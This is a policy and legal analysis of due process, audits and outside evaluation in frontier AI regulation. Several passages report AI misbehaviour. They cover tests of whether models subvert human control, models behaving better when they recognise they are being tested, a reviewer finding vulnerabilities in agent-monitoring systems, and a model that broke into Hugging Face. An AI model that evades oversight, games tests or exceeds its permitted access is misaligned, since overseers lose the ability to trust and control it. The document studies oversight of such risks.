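Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. A requirement to keep risk "acceptable" might well survive a vagueness challenge for those reasons, especially if the regulator published guidance and answered developers' questions before release. The regulator would find it harder to defend a fine for a past release than an order about a future one.

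### An impartial official

In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board tried to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. Every board member had an independent practice and stood to gain customers if the chain's optometrists left. The Supreme Court accepted that the board could not judge the case fairly.

The rule does not stop an agency from investigating a company and then deciding the case. The Court allowed a Wisconsin medical board to do both in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) because nobody had shown that its members were actually biased. An AI regulator could therefore test a model and rule on the results. Its ruling would be easier to challenge if experts employed by a rival voted on it, which is a real risk in a field where a few companies employ many of the specialists.

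### Before or after

The hardest procedural question is usually whether the hearing has to come before the government acts. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the test. George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. The agency gave him its reasons and let him reply in writing, and the payments stopped. He could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, after weighing three factors:

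- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure

Eldridge lost partly because his case depended mainly on medical reports, which an official can judge on paper better than a dispute about who is telling the truth. Much of the evidence about an AI model is also written, such as test results and logs. A developer's hearing might therefore take a week and consist of an exchange of documents and one meeting.

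In a hypothetical case, a regulator wants to block a model that is already on sale because it might help someone attack power grids. If the block is a mistake, it will cost the developer $400 million, because its customers will immediately sign long contracts with a rival. A week-long hearing before the block would reduce the chance of a mistake from 20% to 8%, saving the developer an expected $48 million (0.12 × $400 million).

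The model stays on sale during that week, and might contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe during the week | Expected cost of waiting | Value of a prior hearing | What should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $48 million | The order, with a prompt hearing afterwards |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $48 million | The hearing |

The two sides balance at about 1 in 2,100. The answer also depends on how quickly the developer loses money. Suppose the $400 million loss instead builds up evenly over 20 weeks, and the regulator can hold an equally good hearing a week after its order. A prior hearing would then save only one week's loss, $20 million, in the 12% of cases where it corrects a mistake. That saving averages $2.4 million, so the order should come first even at 1 in 10,000. A fast hearing after the order can therefore give the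 developer much of the protection of a prior one.

Courts do not calculate this way. In *Mathews*, the parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rate was 58.6% or 3.3%, depending on which decisions one counted, and the Court said such statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair. For a frontier model, nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, although the result in the example depends on which is correct. A regulator that wants to skip the hearing also has a reason to choose the higher figure. A statute could limit this by requiring the regulator to explain in writing why a hearing might not finish before the harm occurred.

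### Bad poultry and coal mines

The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company wanted a hearing first and pointed out that the poultry could safely stay in cold storage until then. The Court let the city act at once. The main safeguard was that the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound.

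*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a more carefully designed power. A federal statute required the Interior Department to stop a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. A lower court found this standard too subjective, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the statute defined imminent danger by what a reasonable person would expect to happen before the operator could fix the problem. An operator could also ask for temporary relief, and the department had to respond within five days.

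A power to shut down AI models could follow the same design, but a later lawsuit would protect a developer less well than the Court expected it to protect the poultry's owner. Federal law makes it hard to recover lost profits from the government after a mistaken order, so the review has to be quick enough to lift the order while the model still has a market. Under ARI's blueprint, a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold an emergency order, and the order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

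Reviewing models before release avoids much of the problem. If a regulator receives a model 30 days before its planned launch, it can hold a week-long hearing in that time without exposing the public or delaying the developer.

### Two courts and one developer

In 2026 two federal courts considered what process the Pentagon owed Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk.

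Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August, applying the three *Mathews* factors in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a strong interest in its reputation and its right to compete for federal work, and it estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The risk of a mistake was also high. The Pentagon set out its whole analysis in a four-page memo, and its main fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic learned of the memo's reasoning only after it sued. Lin found that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had asked.

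On the third factor, the government showed no particular need to hurry. Lin accepted that a genuine emergency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But she held that a general appeal to national security was not enough. Without an emergency, the government had to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply, at least in writing. Hegseth's order allowed six months for the transition, which also suggests that the government had time to hear from the company first.

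Lin also reviewed the Pentagon's reasons. The statute required a written determination that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Hegseth had signed a sentence to that effect, but nothing in the record discussed any such measure. Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. The Pentagon's mistake was close to the one in the airbag case, where the agency had ignored the obvious alternative.

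A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told the company of its exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a chance to contest them.

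The memo's technical error mattered less there. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

The cases involved different statutes and records, so they do not flatly contradict each other. But the appeals court's decision carries more weight than the trial judge's, and it suggests that when the government invokes national security, a developer may get a hearing only after the government has acted. A legislature that wants developers to have a hearing before then should write that into the statute.

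### The June 2026 executive order

The federal government already reviews some models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

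The order describes the arrangement as voluntary. It authorises no mandatory licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Its threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part.

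Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies may therefore know rules that smaller competitors have not seen.

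Critics say the review relies on officials' discretion instead of stated standards. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it. The order does not specify when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. About 100 organisations had early access to models in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. The article proposes that developers be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop them. Developers would also get written reasons and an appeal.

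Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who feared that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

The government's main defence of the order is that nobody has to take part. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House presents the order as a balance between innovation and security, made "hand-in-hand" with industry, and contrasts it with the Biden administration's "top-down approach". In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), the head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's voluntary and phased design. There is also a good reason for some secrecy, since developers could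 train a model to do well or badly on a published test.

If the review is voluntary, this defence largely succeeds in law. A developer that chooses to share a model has lost nothing the clause protects, so it has no claim to notice or a hearing. But a review is less voluntary when refusing it has adverse consequences. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though compliance was nominally voluntary. It was a free speech case, but a developer could use the same reasoning if officials threatened it for declining a review.

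Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that gave developers a reason to worry. Harvard Law Review describes the letter as secret and issued without warning. It was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department impose an export licence requirement on a company by writing to it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

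Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic could not have brought the kind of arbitrary-and-capricious claim it won against the Pentagon. It could still have argued that the lack of notice violated the Constitution. Whether or not the government meant the letter as a warning, other developers now know it can withdraw a model without publishing a standard or holding a hearing.

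Older export controls show that the government can publish a threshold and still keep its test secret. According to Tech Policy Press, the rules on encryption have long specified key lengths in bits, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's methods stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the kind of cyberattack a model must be able to carry out before it is covered, and keep the test tasks secret.

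Since August, the administration has obtained more promises from companies but has not published the rules of its own review. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). None of these commitments covers how the NSA picks models for review or how a developer could contest its choice.

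### Does due process favour process-only review?

An opponent of substantive review could argue that these obligations make it too slow and too risky. The regulator has to publish a standard, hold hearings and defend its decisions in court. If its standard is as loose as "acceptable risk", developers will challenge it as vague and officials may abuse it. A regulator that checks only whether a developer published and followed its framework avoids most of these problems and has fewer opportunities to punish a company it dislikes.

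But it does not avoid them altogether. A state that wants to fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework must still prove its case before a neutral judge. Notice can also be a problem, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. If California had sought a penalty, OpenAI could have argued that nobody had warned it of the stricter reading, though that argument would be awkward because OpenAI wrote the framework. The larger difference is in the stakes. A mistaken fine under SB 53 costs at most $1 million per violation, while a mistaken block might cost hundreds of millions, and *Mathews* calls for more procedure when more is at stake.

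Due process also allows a regulator to set standards, provided it makes them known and applies them fairly. Anthropic took a similar position after the June shutdown. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it supported government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In both of Anthropic's disputes with the government, officials acted before the company could answer their concerns, a problem that prompt hearings address.

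A regulator can give clearer notice of some standards than of others. It can tell developers plainly that they must allow at least five attempts per task or explain why they chose a threshold. It cannot yet say as clearly how much catastrophic risk is too much, because nobody can measure that risk well. The need for fair notice is therefore a reason to prefer setting minimum practices and reviewing a developer's reasons over making an open-ended judgement about whether its framework is good enough.

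The slow process for changing such rules also has benefits. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argues that open consultation makes it harder for developers to capture the regulator, and that predictable rules let developers plan.

The opponent's best remaining point is that a developer can sue when the regulator blocks its model, but under *DeShaney* people endangered by a wrongly approved model usually have no claim. A cautious official therefore has a legal reason to approve doubtful models, even if the statute gives the regulator full power to refuse them. Legislators could reduce this imbalance by requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and letting outsiders challenge approvals in court.

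## Auditors and outside evaluators

A regulator can leave much of the reviewing to people outside government. From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire a private auditor, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Illinois auditors will have a legal right to see evidence, but their job is to check compliance, not to judge how dangerous a model is. The outside evaluators can judge that, but they see only what the company has agreed to show them.

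### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its framework. These are their ratings on three of their five criteria.

| Reviewer | Frontier AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
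| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on all three, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining different kinds, for example by pairing one of the Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) with an evaluation firm such as METR. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from 2025, and METR has reviewed several developers' risk reports since then.

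The pairing suits a process review, since an accountant can confirm that a safety committee met, saw the test results and voted. But only someone who has tested models' hacking abilities can judge whether one attempt per task was a defensible test, so evaluation specialists would have to lead any review of reasons or substance.

Those specialists also need more sensitive evidence. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts as low in confidentiality, board minutes as medium, and test results, system logs and model weights as high. A process reviewer can learn much of what they need from minutes, internal reports and interviews, but a reviewer of substance needs the test results and often the model itself. Developers have good reason to guard these. Homewood and colleagues cite research by Benaroch that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000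 and 2020.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls its yearly independent audit a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly keeps the engrossed bill's audit provisions word for word. This fits LegiScan's bill history, *IL SB0315*, which lists four Senate amendments before the Senate vote and none in the House, where the bill passed 110 to 0.

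The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

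The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that normal auditing practice includes interviews, but the developer could refuse on the grounds that the Act entitles the auditor only to "materials".

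The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for ensuring compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible
- the people who carried out the audit, their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest
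- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must generally explain each redaction. This gives the public more than the most comprehensive approach Homewood and colleagues suggest, in which the public sees only a summary.

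The state may see no more than the public does, because the Act guarantees the Attorney General only a redacted copy of the report on request. The developer must keep the full version while a model is in use and for five years afterward, so the state could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The Act also exempts full reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to obtain some.

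The list doesn't require the auditor to say whether the framework is good enough. Even the recommendations concern only how to ensure compliance. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, but the developer carries out that review, and the auditor checks that it happened as described. In the invented case, the framework didn't set the number of attempts at each cyber task, so an auditor could certify substantial compliance without asking why staff allowed only one.

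An auditor could also have to review the substance of a developer's claims, because the audit covers the whole section on frameworks, and that section bans misleading statements, as California's law does. If a developer had publicly called a model's risk very low, the auditor would arguably have to look at the evidence to decide whether that statement was reasonable.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations". The Act's text gives this objection some support, because an auditor has to decide which deviations are material, how much compliance counts as substantial, and whether senior staff have real power. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well developed for company accounts but not for AI safety.

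But the Act does not require auditors to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the most subjective question. Much of the remaining subjectivity would come from vague wording in the developer's own framework, and a developer that dislikes subjective audits can make that wording more precise. An adverse report also carries no penalty by itself, because the Attorney General would still have to prove a violation in court. TechNet's objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, under which private verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are acceptable.

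### Making a promise checkable

The Illinois Act does not specify how an auditor should test a vague commitment. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods.

| Method | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the promise as written | The reviewer passes or fails a company on its promise to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities | Cheapest, but reviewers may disagree about what counts as keeping the promise |
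| Turn the promise into controls | To keep a safety case accurate after release, the company names two people to monitor it, reviews the threats every quarter and meets after each release. The reviewer marks each control yes or no | High, especially if an outside firm designs the controls, and rigid controls may not suit new risks |
| Grade the maturity of the process | The reviewer rates the company's forecasts of when its models will reach a threshold, from level 1 (little or no forecasting) to level 5 (consistently as accurate as the best forecasters) | High and continuing, and staff may spend time refining a process when a single fix would do |

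With the second method, reviewers usually test a random sample of controls, so they can miss failures. Suppose a company has 40 controls and has neglected 4 of them. A reviewer who tests 10 has about a 30% chance of missing all 4. Testing 20 reduces that chance to about 5% but doubles the work.

In the invented case, the developer passes if the reviewer grades its cyber rule as written. Under the second method, the result depends on whether the company, or a firm it pays, listed "record the number of attempts and the reason for it" as a control before the review. The maturity method might do better, because a company with no defined way of choosing the number of attempts would struggle to reach level 3, the usual target, where staff have fully defined the process and carry it out consistently. Even then, the reviewer would learn that the test was poorly managed but not whether one attempt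 was too few.

Illinois auditors must disclose their methodology, so readers will be able to see which approach they took. But a developer that wants an easy audit can choose a firm that assesses its promises as written.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already consider whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about the risk.

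In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see this team's work.

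Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement, on terms Anthropic set.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, which has the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.

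OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

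Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has published the most detail about its terms with OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Apollo's team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

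| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on the agreed grounds |
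| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

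OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

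Von Arx's best point is that employees "help you find your blind spots". One of OpenAI's blind spots was its failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator who talks freely with staff is more likely to hear about a gap like that than one who tests four agreed claims. But a narrow scope does let readers see exactly which claims Apollo tested and which parts it could not assess.

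These terms came from private negotiations. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Without a law or an agreed standard, the next evaluator may get worse terms.

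### An outside review of a risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting against its wishes. The October 2025 review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the March 2026 review covered Opus 4.6. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis* summarises both. METR generally accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, but disputed parts of the argument for it. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence from behavioural tests. METR also thought that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour.

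METR's review is close to what a judge does when reviewing an agency's reasons. METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion while finding the argument for it too weak, and it had more than Anthropic's public report to work from. An Illinois auditor would mainly check whether Anthropic had carried out and published its assessment as promised.

Anthropic's 2025 report and METR's review of it both went through several revisions during the review process. Revision improves a report, but it can also hide how weak the first version was. METR addressed this problem in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. It published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR first received it. The updated review was based on revisions that METR expected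 Anthropic to make to the public report.

METR needed a lot of private material for its review. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In separate work, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer with only the company's documents would probably have missed them.

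METR and Anthropic broadly agreed in these reviews that the risk of sabotage was low. A reviewer who concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to release would face much more pressure, and the company would have a stronger reason to choose another reviewer next time.

### Does government know enough?

Tests by the American and British AI institutes complicate the common argument that government agencies lack the expertise to judge substance. In a joint report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the separate tests they ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The tests covered biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and whether the model's safeguards worked, which is a question about adequacy. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still doing this kind of work in 2026, when it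 tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hard cyber tasks.

Those tests are good evidence that governments can employ people with the right skills, but weaker evidence that they can employ enough of them. The institutes examined one model at a time with the developer's cooperation. A regulator might have to review a dozen frameworks and every major release, sometimes within 30 days and against the company's wishes, which could require far more staff.

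The argument applies more strongly to state governments. Illinois puts an emergency management agency and the Attorney General in charge of its law, but the law doesn't require either to employ anyone who can test a model.

A regulator can also borrow expertise from outside evaluators such as METR, which provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK institute. But regulators and companies then rely on the same small group of specialists, who may become more expensive to hire. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

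The shortage of qualified staff is a good reason for a new regulator to start with limited questions, such as whether a developer can justify its thresholds and test methods. Private firms recruit from the same pool of people, so the shortage is a poor reason to delegate the whole review to them.

### Access and pay

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Suppose future work for a developer is worth $20 million in profit to its auditor, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that work from 5% to 35%. The report then costs the auditor an expected $6 million (0.30 × $20 million). Illinois bans payment that depends on the results, but this incentive remains as long as the developer chooses the auditor. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who overlooks a breach. The main pressure to be strict is reputation, because a developer gains little from the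 approval of an auditor nobody trusts.

The ban on financial interests clearly covers shares, but the Act does not define "financial interest", so the ban may not cover a firm that earns large fees from the developer for other services. Homewood and colleagues list such fees as a conflict of interest that can make reviewers too generous.

The same problem affects evaluators who judge substance. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and says that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this conflict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public bodies, including the UK institute.

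But METR still needs the companies to give it access, and much of its research depends on free use of their models. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account, as METR disclosed at the top. An evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access if it publishes something the company dislikes.

Either kind of review can go wrong when the reviewer depends on the company for access. A process auditor who doesn't see the minutes can't tell whether the safety committee met, and an evaluator who doesn't see failed tests may conclude that a model is safer than it is. Staff may also keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or legal trouble. Illinois partly addresses this by giving the auditor a statutory right to materials, which METR and Apollo lack.

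Delegated review has failed in aviation too. Legislators could reduce the risk for AI by letting the state choose the reviewer and charge the developer. The Illinois Act already makes each large developer pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, so lawmakers could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the agency assign auditors. Congress could make the same change to the FRONTIER Act, which leaves each developer to hire its own verifier.

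## Results of process and substantive review in other industries

Other industries have decades of experience with both kinds of review. American meat plants write their own safety plans, banks have calculated their own risks, and an oil company in the British North Sea cannot run a platform until a regulator accepts its argument that the platform is safe. These industries have results on record, while SB 53 is too new to have many. However, none of them is much like frontier AI, where serious accidents are few, there is no agreed way to measure the danger, and a product can be out of date within months.

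### Rules that make firms plan

A government can tell a factory which filter to fit, or it can limit what leaves the chimney. Under management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) analysed in *Management-Based Regulation*, it can instead require the factory to study its own pollution, write a plan for reducing it and, usually, carry out the plan. SB 53 works in much the same way.

Coglianese and Lazer expect planning rules to work better than the alternatives when firms differ or change too much for one technical rule to suit them all and the government cannot cheaply measure the result it wants. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But they point out that the same conditions can make it hard for an official to recognise good management.

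They also worked out when a firm needs to be compelled. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's own gain from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on M's expected value, E(M).

| Before planning | After planning | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| E(M) is more than C | M is positive | Nothing |
| E(M) is less than C | M is positive | Planning |
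| E(M) is more than C | M is negative | Carrying out the plan |
| E(M) is less than C | M is negative | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the last row is probably the most common. A safety test that could delay a profitable AI model belongs in that row, because the test costs money to run and costs far more if it finds a problem.

A duty to act on the findings can also discourage a firm from looking. In one of their examples, a study gives a firm a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to itself, and a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix. On average, the firm loses $100,000 by doing the study (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), before counting the cost of the study itself. The developer in the invented case had a similar reason to give its model one attempt at each cyber task instead of five. A regulator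 needs to know how hard a firm looked, and it can't learn that by checking that a plan exists.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation for AI. They argue that fixed rules suit AI badly because it has so many uses and changes so quickly. They would instead require firms to identify possible failures, test for them, keep records and monitor their systems after release. One of their examples is the self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

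A reviewer who asked for that would be judging the quality of the plan. *Leashes, not guardrails* argues mainly against writing technical detail into law, and its argument is compatible with extensive substantive review. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may produce plans only for show unless somebody audits them, and suggest that a regulator might even have to approve the plans for AI with known problems. Fish processing shows that the same kind of planning rule can come with either kind of review. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canadian regulators approved processors' safety plans in advance, while American regulators read them afterwards, on visits about once a year.

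### Factories, meat plants and pipelines

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the laws' effect using data on just over 31,000 factories inside and outside those states. Factories under the laws cut their toxic releases by more pounds than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. An earlier version of the analysis put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds.

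This is good evidence from a large sample, although the factories reported the releases themselves. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and treats the states' pollution-prevention programmes as voluntary initiatives. It credits them with an 11 to 15% cut in annual releases. Both studies find that the programmes helped, but leave some doubt about how much of the improvement came from a legal duty to plan.

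Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use less of certain chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans, much as environmental impact law lets an agency go ahead with a project once it has studied the harm. In one survey, about 80% of factories had carried out at least some of their planned projects anyway. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so many factories only had to notice the opportunity to have a reason to act. AI safeguards, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring, are more likely to cost money, and a developer that only had to write a plan might well not implement the safeguards in it.

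The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report from the main scientific advisory bodies in the United States, warns that the improvement from planning rules may also fade over time, citing Bennear's study among others. Firms solve the easier problems first, and at some firms the yearly plan then becomes a paperwork exercise, which offshore workers call "pencil-whipping". New AI models bring new problems, so developers may not run out of easy ones as quickly, but their staff can still copy last year's answers.

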